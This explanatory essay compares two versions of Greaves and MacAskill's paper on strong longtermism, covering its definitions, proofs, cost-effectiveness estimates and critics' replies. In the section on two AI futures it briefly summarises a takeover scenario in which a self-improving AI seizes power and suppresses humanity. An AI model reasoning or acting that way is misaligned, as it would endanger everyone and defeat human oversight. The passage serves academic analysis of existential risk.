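# Greaves and MacAskill's revisions to "The Case for Strong Longtermism," 2019–2021

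## What the paper claims, and how the claim was redefined

Strong longtermism is the view that what matters most about our actions today is their impact on the far future. It goes further than longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with ensuring that the far future goes well. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued for the stronger view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (the 2019 version), a working paper they circulated in September 2019, labelled "Work in Progress". In June 2021 they replaced it with a substantially rewritten paper of the same title (the 2021 version).

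On 9 August 2021 the Global Priorities Institute (2021), in *New Global Priorities Institute working papers*, listed four main changes to "The Case for Strong Longtermism." The new version revised the definition of the thesis and gave more detail on opportunities to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of something comparably bad and irreversible. It also added a section on fanaticism, the worry about giving up a near-certain good for a tiny probability of an enormously larger one, and a section on cluelessness, the worry that we cannot judge the far-future value of our actions even in expectation. The notice gives no reasons for the changes. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) later included the paper in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press).

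### The argument both versions share

The first premise is that the expected number of future people, meaning the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability, is enormous. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, it has some 200,000 years left, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years. Even a small chance of humanity lasting that long makes the average enormous. The second premise is that some things we can do now would predictably make that future better.

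Both versions also assume that a benefit does not matter less merely because it comes later, and the argument depends on this assumption. If we discounted well-being at 1% a year, and population and well-being stayed constant, the first century would count for more than the entire infinite future after it.

In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill gave a simple model of how these pieces fit together. Let ΔS be the average yearly difference in expected value between two actions over a short run of t years, and let ΔL be the same average over the rest of history, up to some final date T. The total difference is t·ΔS + (T − t)·ΔL. If the short run is 100 years and civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the long run has an expected length of 10 million years, 100,000 times the short run. The far-future effect then decides which action is better as long as its yearly average is more than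 a hundred-thousandth of the size of the near-future one.

That is a weak requirement, but an action whose effects die out would still fail it. The "washing-out hypothesis" is Greaves and MacAskill's name for the claim that expected effects fade fast enough for the near future to dominate. They accept it for trivial choices, such as whether to click one's fingers. For weightier choices, they appeal to persistent states ("attractor states" in the 2019 version), which are conditions we should expect to last extremely long once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. If an action changes the probability that the world settles into a better persistent state rather than a worse one, its effects do not fade.

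### Two definitions

Each version has an axiological thesis, about which options are better, and a deontic thesis, about what one ought to do. The axiological definition matters most because the argument for the deontic thesis relies on the axiological one. In both versions, the axiological thesis is an ex ante claim, meaning that it concerns the value of options given the information available at the time of decision.

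| | 2019 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | "a wide class of decision situations" | "the most important decision situations facing agents today" |
| Which options | The single option that is best ex ante | Every option that is near-best overall |
| What must be true of them | It lies in "a fairly small subset" of options with the best ex ante effects on the very long-run future | (i) They are near-best for the far future, and (ii) they deliver much larger benefits there than in the near future |
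| Start of the far future | 100 or even 1,000 years from now | A surprisingly long time from now, say 100 years |

In the 2021 version, an option is "near-best" if its benefit is proportionally close to the largest available. The baseline, with zero benefit, is a situation in which the money or time goes to waste.

The 2021 thesis covers fewer decisions than the 2019 thesis, but it is stronger for each decision it covers. Suppose one project would do 100 units of good, all in the far future, and another would do 92, all within the century. The 2019 condition holds because the best option is also best for the long run. If any option with more than 90% of the best option's value counts as near-best, the 2021 condition fails, because the second project is near-best overall but does nothing for the far future.

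Clause (ii) rules out a different kind of case. Suppose one project does 100 units of good now and 1 unit in the far future, while the only alternative does nothing now and half a unit in the far future. The first project is best both overall and for the far future, so it satisfies the 2019 definition and clause (i), even though nearly all of its value lies in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill in effect concede that clause (i) allows this. They write that it gives a sense in which far-future effects are "the most important" if the matching statement about near-future effects is not also true. They believe this condition holds but do not argue for it, and clause (ii) does not depend on it.

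The new wording is also more exact. A "fairly small subset" sounds like a small number of options, but the 2019 argument uses the phrase to mean every option that achieves at least nine-tenths of the best available far-future improvement. Hundreds of projects might meet that threshold.

### The benefit ratio

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill argue for a condition called the benefit ratio, then derive the two clauses from it in an appendix. The condition is that the largest available far-future benefit, leaving aside options that do net harm in the near future, is many times the largest available near-future benefit.

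If the ratio is 10 and the largest far-future benefit available without net near-future harm is 100 units, then no option can produce more than 10 units of near-future benefit. This example, like the proof, assumes that an option's overall benefit is the sum of its near-future and far-future benefits.

1. Some option delivers the 100 units and does no net harm in the near future, so the best option overall is worth at least 100.
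2. Any option with 90% of the available overall benefit is therefore worth at least 90.
3. At most 10 of those 90 units can come from the near future. At least 80 come from the far future.
4. Eighty is eight times 10, so the option does at least 8 times as much good in the far future as in the near future. That is clause (ii).
5. If no option on the table does net near-future harm, then 100 units is the largest far-future benefit available at all, and the option delivers at least 80% of it. That is clause (i).

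In general, if the ratio is n and options fall short of the best by at most a fraction ε, the guaranteed share of far-future benefit is 1 − ε − 1/n, and the guaranteed multiple is (1 − ε)n − 1. With ε = 0.1, a ratio of 100 gives 89% and 89 times. A ratio of 2 gives 40% and 0.8 times, which would be too weak to be interesting, so the "many times" in the definition is essential.

Only the result for clause (i) requires removing options that do net near-future harm. For example, an added option that does 200 units of far-future good and 99 units of near-future harm would have a net value of 101. The harmless option worth 100 would still be near-best overall but would deliver only half of the available far-future benefit, so clause (i) would fail, though clause (ii) would still hold. Greaves and MacAskill call the removal "innocuous in the context of our argument", and for projects like asteroid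 detection it probably is. But the definition contains no such restriction, so the result proved in the appendix is slightly weaker than the claim as defined.

The 2019 version contains an earlier, informal form of this proof. Greaves and MacAskill consider two cases for the option that is best for the short run. If that option is also among the best for the long run, the thesis follows "almost trivially," because either it is the best option overall or any option that beats it must be even better for the long run. If it is not among the best for the long run, they argue that the largest available long-run improvement is at least ten times the largest short-run one, so the best option overall must have at least nine-tenths of the best long-run value. Otherwise no short-run gain could make up the shortfall.

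With ε = 0 and n = 10, the 2021 formula gives the same nine-tenths. The second case never uses the supposition that separates it from the first, so the division into cases was unnecessary. The assumption about harm, that none of the options does significant net damage in the short term, had already appeared in a parenthesis. The appendix adds the extension from the best option to all the near-best ones, and the result about the size of far-future benefits relative to near-future ones.

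### What moved and what went

The 2019 version centres on Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who will fund whatever project most improves the world. Greaves and MacAskill defend the thesis for her and then extend it beyond her case. The 2021 version starts with a society deciding how to spend its resources on any cause, then scales the result down to Shivani. If $1 billion can cut the chance of an asteroid collision this century by 1 in 120,000, her $10,000 can cut it by 1 in 12 billion. They call this reasoning "naive" but "approximately correct". It would fail if small donors had nothing useful to fund, but organisations working on these risks accept donations of all sizes. It would also fail if large sums did disproportionately more good than small ones, but Greaves and MacAskill think diminishing returns are much more likely. The remaining objection, that a 1 in 12 billion chance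 is too small to guide her decision, is part of the debate about fanaticism.

Both versions use the example of Adam, a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research. The 2019 version uses him to show how far the thesis might extend beyond philanthropy. In the 2021 version, career choice is one of the three kinds of decision on which the thesis rests, along with how society spends its money and how an individual donor does.

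The revised paper drops the example of Sophie, a grantmaker comparing two programmes that treat children for parasitic worms. One treats more children per dollar, but the other operates in a country with faster economic growth, where the gains in later income compound more. Looking further ahead could reverse the ranking, and Greaves and MacAskill used the example to suggest that their thesis holds even within a single cause. They admitted that it involved decades rather than millennia. Because they define the far future as at least 100 years away, most of the benefits that reverse the ranking are near-future benefits, and the example illustrates long-range planning more than strong longtermism.

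The best-known deletion is a remark about method. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions we can in the first instance "often simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". The abstract, which the forum post *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)* reproduces, made the same remark without the words "in the first instance". Critics, including Masrani in *against longtermism* (2020), focused on the remark. The institute's notice does not mention the deletion.

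Greaves and MacAskill keep a milder version of the earlier claim. They now write that, where clause (i) holds, someone looking for the near-best options can start by "focussing in the first instance only on far-future effects". Clause (i) guarantees that shortlisting by far-future effects will not exclude any near-best option, but some options on the shortlist may not be near-best, so one still has to consider near-future effects. Greaves and MacAskill add that they do not believe available near-future benefits are small in any absolute sense.

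They also became less confident about the thesis's scope. In 2019 they thought it "likely" that the thesis held for a fairly wide variety of other decisions if it held for Shivani's. In 2021 they called it "possible, but far from obvious" that far-future effects matter more in a much wider class of decisions, such as whether to have a child or what policy a government should adopt within a narrow field. Other texts still use looser wording. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend the claim for "many situations". In *Summary*, the institute's short account of the 2021 version, Thornley states the axiological thesis without restricting it to particular decisions.

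### Which decisions count as the most important?

The new scope could make the claim look circular. Greaves and MacAskill rank decisions by how much they matter for the well-being of present and future beings together. In their conclusion, they say that we can influence the far future in the decisions they discuss, and that "precisely because of this" those decisions are among the most important we face. If far-future impact helps a decision count as one of the most important, it is not very surprising that far-future impact dominates the most important decisions.

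The 2021 thesis could still turn out to be false. If the washing-out hypothesis were true everywhere, the decisions with the most at stake might concern war or public health, their stakes would lie within the century, and both clauses would fail. The thesis is roughly that the largest stakes in any decision now open to us lie more than a century away. But it is easier to satisfy than a thesis with an independent test of importance would be. A central bank's decision on interest rates is important because of the number of living people it affects, and nothing in the 2021 version shows that the clauses hold for that decision.

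A smaller logical problem is that Greaves and MacAskill claim in their introduction that their three kinds of decision "collectively constitute" the most important ones, but say in the conclusion that the three are only "among" the most important. The argument depends on the first wording, because the thesis as defined is false if the clauses fail for other decisions that matter as much.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), Greaves and Tarsney grant the standard argument for strong longtermism and ask how much it supports. They conclude that it covers only a narrow class of decisions: those made by philanthropists and policymakers dividing money between causes, people choosing careers, and regulators in a few fields such as AI and biotechnology. A transport minister's budget decisions fall outside this class because higher authorities or the courts would stop the minister from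 donating the money to AI safety research. Everyday choices such as what to eat for breakfast also fall outside it, because the options don't include anything like an arms treaty.

Greaves and Tarsney consider a "many levers" argument for wider scope. Economic growth, education, social norms and much else probably make some difference to the far future, and nearly every choice slightly affects one of them. An expensive breakfast, for example, leaves less money to save. Since the future is so large, even that small effect might outweigh the pleasure of the meal. Greaves and Tarsney find the argument "suggestive but inconclusive", because it depends on how much more valuable work on existential risk is than the best near-future spending, which nobody has established. Near-term effects may well outweigh such faint long-term ones if the factor is ten or a hundred, but may not if it is ten or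 more orders of magnitude.

### Thorstad on rare options

David Thorstad makes the sceptical case in more detail in *The scope of longtermism* (2021), which defended the "rarity thesis" that options vindicating longtermism in a given decision are rare. The later journal version uses the 2019 definition. Thorstad explains in a footnote that the 2021 definition covers only the most important decisions, and he does not want to rule out wider scopes in advance. He then restricts his target to what he calls swamping longtermism, which requires the best option to be near-best for the long run and its expected long-run benefit to exceed the expected short-run effect of every available option. The second requirement is close to clause (ii), with "larger" in place of "much larger". Thorstad's target therefore combines the wide scope of the 2019 definition with something like the extra requirement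 of the 2021 definition, a combination found in neither.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that the probability of large long-run impacts may fall faster than their value rises. If an option's long-run impact followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives saved, the chance of an impact above fifty lives would be less than one in a million, and astronomical impacts would add almost nothing to the expected value. He finds support in economic research on persistence. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some influences do seem to last, such as the plough's effect on gender roles or the slave trade's effect on social trust. But Thorstad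 regards these findings as few and disputed, and most of the causes had short-run effects of comparable size.

Good and bad possibilities may also cancel each other out. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or might kill her chief opponent. Thorstad argues that when we have little evidence about the long run, our probabilities should stay roughly symmetric around zero, so the expected value will be small. He calls this "washing out", which is confusing because Greaves and MacAskill use the phrase for effects that fade with time.

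The last factor is which options people know they have. One swamping option is enough to make the thesis true of a decision, so someone choosing among millions of options would quite likely have one, but real people choose among a handful. Thorstad imagines a donor with $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. There may be seventeen children whose treatment on exactly the right days would improve the course of history, but the donor does not know who they are and is choosing among half a dozen charities.

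Thorstad allows exceptions, and his main one is the Spaceguard Survey, the American programme to track dangerous asteroids. The three factors apply only weakly to it because survival can last a very long time, astronomers have good data and a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress knew the programme was available.

Most of this does little to weaken the 2021 thesis. A society that can spend on anything has a huge set of options and needs only one good one, so it matters little if good options are rare. Thorstad threatens the thesis more when he asks whether other work on existential risk resembles the asteroid case. For engineered pandemics and rogue AI, he thinks the evidence is thinner, forecasting is harder and there is a real chance of backfiring, though he does not claim to have refuted the case for such work. Greaves and MacAskill cannot easily rely on asteroids instead,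 because on the most cautious of their three estimates of the future population, AI safety is the only opportunity they quantify that is both still open to funders and better than buying antimalarial bednets.

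## The extinction-risk and AI estimates, before and after

In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill used a single population figure of 1 quadrillion (10^15) expected future people. It combines the 1% chance of a billion-year future from their simple model with 10 billion people living in each century. They thought the figure conservative, mainly because it leaves out space settlement. If humanity lived for a billion years in 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems, with Earth's present population in each, there would be 10^24 people. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that future would add a quadrillion expected people.

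### What a donor could do in 2019

The 2019 version describes five kinds of project that Shivani, a donor with $10,000, could fund. One is to speed up progress. If everything due in 2030 happened in 2029 and history carried on from there, civilisation would gain a year at its final standard of living and lose a year at today's. That trade is worth little if well-being soon levels off, but a great deal if the last generations number 10^17 people with lives ten times as good as ours. If faster progress also brings the end of civilisation forward by a year, the only effect is that we lose the year 2029.

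For extinction risk, Greaves and MacAskill used Jason Matheny's 2007 estimate that spending $20 billion on asteroid defences would save an expected 8 billion life-years, at $2.50 each. They treated this as a lower bound on cost-effectiveness because they thought work on AI and synthetic biology was highly likely to do better.

The other three examples do not involve extinction. Climate change might slow growth permanently or reduce the population the Earth can support, though according to a footnote, the damage might instead be a costly but temporary period of adaptation. A world government with a bad constitution might last indefinitely, since it would have no rival states and could use AI-controlled police and armies against rebels. AI systems more intelligent than humans could copy themselves and their goals indefinitely.

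Only world government and AI have a worked calculation. For world government, the assumptions are a 1% chance that one forms within a century, a 0.1% improvement in the average life under it from $1 billion of grants, and a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until the end of civilisation. Multiplied together, these come to one hundred-millionth of the value of the future, or 10 million lives. Shivani's $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of the $1 billion, so her share is 100 lives. For AI, the assumption is that $1 billion would cut the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.001%, which is worth 10 billion lives, so her share is 100,000. If she spent her $10,000 on bednets instead, at $3,500 per life, it would save about three people.

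Both calculations begin with "suppose", and Greaves and MacAskill offer no evidence for the individual inputs. They rely on the weaker claim that any reasonable person would find at least one such project better than the best near-term spending.

### Three sizes of future

The 2021 version replaces the quadrillion with three estimates that draw on Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), a technical report for the Global Priorities Institute. Newberry multiplies the number of centuries civilisation might last by the number of lives each century could support. A million years on Earth at 10 billion lives a century gives 10^14 lives. Settling the Solar System gives about 10^27, and settling the Milky Way gives about 10^36, or 10^45 if conscious digital minds are possible.

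The largest scenario dominates any average over numbers like these. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected people, however likely the other scenarios are. Greaves and MacAskill chose 10^24 as their main estimate and described it as the least that any reasonable person could expect. They also sympathized somewhat with readers who did not want the whole case to depend on tiny credences in speculative futures. Their low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of anything bigger. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, rules out both space settlement and digital minds. The 2019 figure is ten times the restricted estimate and a thousandth of the low one.

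Newberry's best estimate is about 10^30, and an "extremely conservative reader" supposedly arrives at 10^28. This reader gives humanity no chance of settling the Milky Way and a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, and expects digital minds to get a trillionth of humanity's resources. But a ten-thousandth of the Solar System's 10^27 is 10^23, and on Newberry's figures the digital minds add only about a thousandth of that. The 10^28 comes from a simulation that draws its inputs at random. Wide input ranges can raise the average, but Newberry does not explain why the result is 100,000 times higher. If 10^23 is right, this reader's estimate is slightly below the supposed minimum for reasonable people. That hardly weakens the argument, since 10^23 is still far above the low estimate.

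### What $100 buys in 2021

The 2021 version quantifies only two kinds of project, reducing extinction risk and shaping artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It drops faster progress and climate change from the list of opportunities and mentions world government only in a footnote about other areas one might consider. The benchmark is now $4,000 per life saved with bednets, or 0.025 lives per $100.

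Each result is the probability of the disaster this century, multiplied by the proportion of that probability the money would remove and by the number of future people, then divided by the cost.

- **Asteroids.** NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012. The chance of an asteroid at least 10 km wide hitting the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1% chance that such an impact would cause extinction, and that advance warning would cut that risk by 5%. After the survey, the remaining chance of an impact in the next century is about 1 in 150 million, and finding the last large asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion more.
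- **Pandemics.** The inputs come from Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Their three methods put the risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next century anywhere from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill drop the method with the highest results, which its own creators call flawed, and average the other two to get 1 in 22,000. Spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this by 1%.
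- **AI.** They assume a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of it.

| Opportunity | Cost | Cut in risk | Lives per $100, main (10^24) | Low (10^18) | Restricted (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey (to 2012) | $71 million | 1 in 3 billion | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
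| Pandemic preparedness | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | – | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main and low estimates, every project beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only project still open to funders that beats them, by a factor of 4,000. Pandemic preparedness falls just short. The Spaceguard Survey passes, but nobody can fund it again. The abandoned world-government calculation would also have passed, since a future of 10^14 people gives 0.1 lives per $100, four times the bednet benchmark.

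Ranking the interventions by quality of evidence would almost reverse their order. Greaves and MacAskill call asteroid defence a relatively robust example, yet on their figures a dollar spent on AI safety does over three million times as much good as a dollar spent on further asteroid detection. They also say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety.

Even the asteroid figures are less certain than they look. They follow Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021), where the 5% is an explicit placeholder. Newberry puts total spending on detection up to 2021 at about $600 million. Assuming a future of 10^14 people, that is $18,000 per life, which is much less cost-effective than bednets. Counting only the $71 million spent by 2012 gives about $2,100 per life, so whether Spaceguard beats bednets depends on which years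 of spending are included.

For further detection, Newberry gives a much lower cost of $1,800 per life. He treats 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction by asteroid and assumes that the work would remove nearly all of that risk. Greaves and MacAskill treat the same number as the chance of a collision and then apply the 1% and 5% factors, which raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life. The table uses this more cautious reading.

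### How the AI figure depends on its inputs

In both versions, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion would cut the risk of AI catastrophe by 0.001%. They simply assumed this figure in 2019, then derived it in 2021 by taking 1% of 0.1%. Since the figure is the same, the AI estimate changed only because their estimates of the size of the future did. They valued $100 of spending at 1,000 lives in 2019, and in 2021 at a trillion lives on their main estimate and 100 on their restricted one.

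A reader can at least dispute each half of the derivation separately. The 0.1% risk has some outside support. A survey of 352 AI researchers, published in 2018, found a median estimate of 5% for existential risk from human-level machine intelligence, as did a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Using 5% instead of 0.1% would multiply every AI result by 50. The 1% reduction has no comparable source. Greaves and MacAskill estimate it themselves, after observing that the field is extremely neglected.

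Work on AI risk was neglected when Greaves and MacAskill were writing. Their evidence was that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, spent under $30 million a year on it. At that rate, it would take more than three decades to spend $1 billion. They call neglectedness crucial to their argument and say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects. A better-funded field should have fewer cheap opportunities left, so today's donor cannot assume the 1% still holds.

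Still, only a very large change would reverse the comparison with bednets. On the restricted estimate, $1 billion would have to reduce the risk by less than 1 in 400 million. Changes in the estimated cost of saving a life with bednets matter much less. The 2019 and 2021 versions used figures of about $3,500 and $4,000 from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Thorstad later cited a GiveWell figure of $5,000. On the restricted estimate, pandemic preparedness would be as cost-effective as bednets if bednets saved a life for about $5,500. AI safety would be more cost-effective than bednets at any of these prices.

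Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that bednets may not be the best near-term option either. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that eradicating smallpox cost about $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars and probably saved millions of lives. If that means at least two million, each life saved cost $750 or less. A project that good would be far more cost-effective than pandemic preparedness on the restricted estimate, but AI safety would still be several hundred times more cost-effective.

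### Two AI futures, and who should care about them

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways AI could go permanently wrong. In one, the takeover scenario, a human-level system redesigns itself until it is superintelligent. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer threats, so the system has reason to seize power and to eliminate or permanently suppress humanity.

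In the entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellion and an AI army removes the risk of a coup, an idea that the 2019 version used in its example of world government. Before dying, the leader hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. Engineers could program those goals directly, the system could learn them from the leader's speech and behaviour, or someone could scan the leader's brain and run it as software.

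Either regime could last as long as civilisation does, because software can copy itself and need not age. Either might also have a large population. Building the grandest possible temples, to take one of their examples, would be easier with the resources of many star systems and a huge workforce.

This matters because of person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so nobody is worse off. Someone with this view can therefore reject most of the benefits claimed for asteroid and pandemic work. But if there will be a vast population either way, improving those people's lives should appeal to nearly everyone. Greaves and MacAskill make an exception for "narrow" person-affecting views, on which outcomes containing different people can't be compared, and they consider those views implausible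 for that reason. The same reply works for readers who expect the future to contain more bad than good, since they should want to improve a civilisation that will exist anyway, even if they may not want to prevent extinction.

This principle is persuasive, but the number in the table does not follow from it. The estimate counts every AI catastrophe as the loss of all future lives. Greaves and MacAskill never say how much of the 0.1% risk consists of futures in which a large population survives, which a reader who holds a person-affecting view needs to know.

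If an AI catastrophe simply kills everyone, a person-affecting view still counts the deaths of about 8 billion living people. Spending $1 billion to cut that risk by 1 in 100,000 would save 80,000 expected lives, or 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve. If the risk is the survey's 5% instead of 0.1%, the figure rises to 0.4, well above the bednet figure. But these lives are saved in the near future, so they don't support strong longtermism.

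Suppose that 1% of the risk consists of futures with 10^14 people, whose lives are bad enough to cancel the value they would otherwise have had. If the money is equally effective at preventing those futures, $100 does as much good as saving one life, 40 times the benchmark. The share would have to fall to 1 in 4,000 for bednets to do as much good per dollar. So the argument probably holds without the missing number, provided that spending on AI safety reduces the risk of entrenchment as well as takeover. That condition may not hold, because research that makes AI systems do what their owners intend might not help stop a dictator who owns one.

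Another difficulty is that the restricted estimate gives no weight to digital minds. If a takeover eliminates humanity, the remaining population matters only if the AIs are conscious. A reader who accepts both the restricted estimate and a person-affecting view has to set those takeovers aside, leaving only entrenchment and takeovers that keep humans alive under permanent suppression.

### Thorstad's corrections

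Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts total utilitarianism for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. One of his objections concerns risk added up over all of history. Nick Bostrom had claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming a future of 10^16 people spread over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must average no more than about two in a million. Thorstad argues that we might be able to make this century safer, but that we have little control over the ten million centuries after it.

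Greaves and MacAskill quoted Bostrom's claim with approval in 2019. In 2021 they made a similar claim about "near-term risk" specifically, and their pandemic calculation counts only the reduction in the next 100 years. This part of the criticism therefore applies more strongly to the 2019 version.

Thorstad's point about background risk applies to both estimates. Preventing one disaster is worth less if another is likely to follow. An expected future of a million years on Earth implies an average extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, while many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the expected number of future people would fall from 10^14 to 4 × 10^10. At 1% per century, it would be about 10^12.

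Thorstad recalculates the two methods that Greaves and MacAskill kept and finds pandemic work much less cost-effective than global health. Biosecurity costs at least $35,000 per life-year with a background risk of 20%, and at least $1,800 with a risk of 1%, compared with a rough benchmark of $100 for global health.

AI safety holds up better with 4 × 10^10 future people. The 2021 inputs give 0.04 lives per $100, which is more than bednets but by less than a factor of two. The benefit ratio requires the far-future benefit to be many times larger, so this is not enough. But a reader who puts total risk at 20% a century is unlikely to put the risk from AI at only 0.1%. The survey's 5% gives 2 lives per $100, or 80 times the bednet benchmark.

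The last complaint is that estimates based on carrying capacity count the people who could live rather than the people demographers expect to be born. Fertility is falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which it settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If the total is 30 billion, AI safety yields 0.03 lives per $100, and many of those people would be born within the next century, too soon to count as the far future. The problem remains even with space settlement. In a model that Thorstad adapts from Christian Tarsney, long-term work beats near-term work only if extinction risk is below 1.3% per century. That threshold drops to about 0.15% if expansion slows to allow each colony a thousand years to fill up.

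Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* supplied several of the risk figures above, replied in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He objected to the word "mistakes" because, in his view, Thorstad had mostly swapped one set of modelling assumptions for another. He also argued that there only has to be some chance that risk eventually falls low enough for humanity to be safe for a billion years, and that no single grant has to achieve this. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, and a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long would by itself give humanity an expected lifespan of over a million years. Ord added that including scenarios of population collapse would not change the average much.

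Ord said that assuming risk stays high is more contentious than assuming it falls. Another commenter asked why and called this the main point of disagreement, which seems right. Even a small probability of lasting safety is enough to keep the AI estimate high. If there is a 1% chance that humanity survives this century's dangers and then lasts the full million years, the expected population is at least 10^12 even if every other future is short. AI safety then yields about one life per $100. Pandemic preparedness yields 0.0002 lives per $100, still far fewer than bednets. Ord accepted that much of the value in this reasoning comes from the extreme tail of the distribution, and suggested that a better criticism would leave the estimates alone and question whether we should act on expected value at all.

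## The objections the revision took up

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill called the washing-out hypothesis the most serious objection. That version has no section on cluelessness or fanaticism. They cite the literature on cluelessness in a footnote, to point out that an action's actual effects do not fade even if its expected effects do, and they discuss small chances of huge gains under the heading of risk aversion. At the end of the 2021 version, they name the three weakest points in their case: the cost-effectiveness numbers, the treatment of cluelessness, and the worry that expected value is too "fanatical" a guide when probabilities are tiny.

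The 2021 list omits washing-out, though Greaves and MacAskill still argue against it. Anyone who believes that effects fade quickly can express that doubt as a low cost-effectiveness estimate, so the new objection partly covers the old one.

### Five worries about cluelessness

Simple cluelessness arises even for trivial choices. Going to the shops today rather than tomorrow slightly changes other people's days, eventually changes which children they conceive, and so has enormous consequences that nobody can foresee. Greaves and MacAskill accept this, but they think the unforeseeable good and bad effects plausibly cancel out in expectation. Funding AI safety research is different because it might produce the benefit its funders intend. Greaves and MacAskill think it "overly pessimistic" to insist that the research is just as likely to backfire.

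This answers the worry about accidents, but it does less for a donor who has specific reasons to expect both harm and good and cannot tell how to weigh them. A commenter on *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)* (2021), a forum post by MichaelA, gave examples of how safety work might do harm. It might create a false sense of security, advertise what AI can do and so speed up its development, or slow down the countries that care most about safety while others catch up. Such reasons do not cancel out as accidents do. The donor's main difficulty is telling whether the money lowers or raises the risk, since even a minute cut would be enough to match bednets. On that question, the 2021 version offers little more than the remark about pessimism.

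Conscious unawareness means knowing that one has probably failed to think of something important. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future would probably not have considered hastening the scientific revolution, and might have spread Christianity by force instead. Greaves and MacAskill see no need to change the method of calculation. They argue that missing a consideration is like missing a fact. It may lead to a worse decision, but the decision can still be rational given what one knew. A model can include a catch-all possibility for everything one has not thought of. Overlooked options do not weaken the argument, because it requires only that one option be good enough.

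That last point holds for overlooked options but not for overlooked consequences. The medieval missionary picked a bad project, and any lower bound he put on its benefits would also have been wrong. A catch-all possibility would have helped him only if he had some idea what it was worth. Greaves and MacAskill say their numbers are reasonable even after allowing for unawareness, but none of their calculations includes a term for it.

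According to the arbitrariness objection, so little evidence constrains the paper's numbers that a critic might say the argument only reflects Greaves and MacAskill's opinions. In 2019 they admitted to "an uncomfortable feeling of picking numbers". In 2021 they expressed "some sympathy" with the objection and gave a case in which their thesis fails. They suppose that there will be 10^14 future people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that chance. The spending would then cut the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which is worth 10,000 lives. That is 0.001 lives per $100, a twenty-fifth of what bednets achieve.

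Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of a 0.001% risk and a tiny reduction in it unreasonable. A survey supports them on the risk, since its median for existential risk from AI is 5%, 5,000 times higher. For the reduction, they have only their own estimate of 1%. But the spending does worse than bednets only if both figures are that low. With a 0.1% risk, the tiny reduction still yields 0.1 lives per $100, four times the bednet figure, and with a 0.001% risk, a 1% reduction yields one life per $100.

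So if the estimate of 10^14 future lives is right, a sceptic has to be very pessimistic on two counts. If it is too high, the sceptic's job is much easier. On Thorstad's assumption of a constant 20% risk per century, AI safety only narrowly beats bednets, and halving either of Greaves and MacAskill's AI inputs reverses the result. Whether the assumptions on which their argument fails are unreasonable therefore depends heavily on the size of the future. On that question, Ord's point about a small chance of lasting safety helps them more than anything they say about cluelessness.

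Both versions suggest that if the estimates are too uncertain, the money could instead fund research into which projects work, or be saved until something better turns up. The saver is Shivani in the 2019 version and a whole society with a sovereign wealth fund in the 2021 version, where Greaves and MacAskill cite Benjamin Franklin, who invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. To reject both options, a critic must make the strong claim that nobody will ever find a good long-term project. But the research has value only if there is such a project to find and later funders act on the results.

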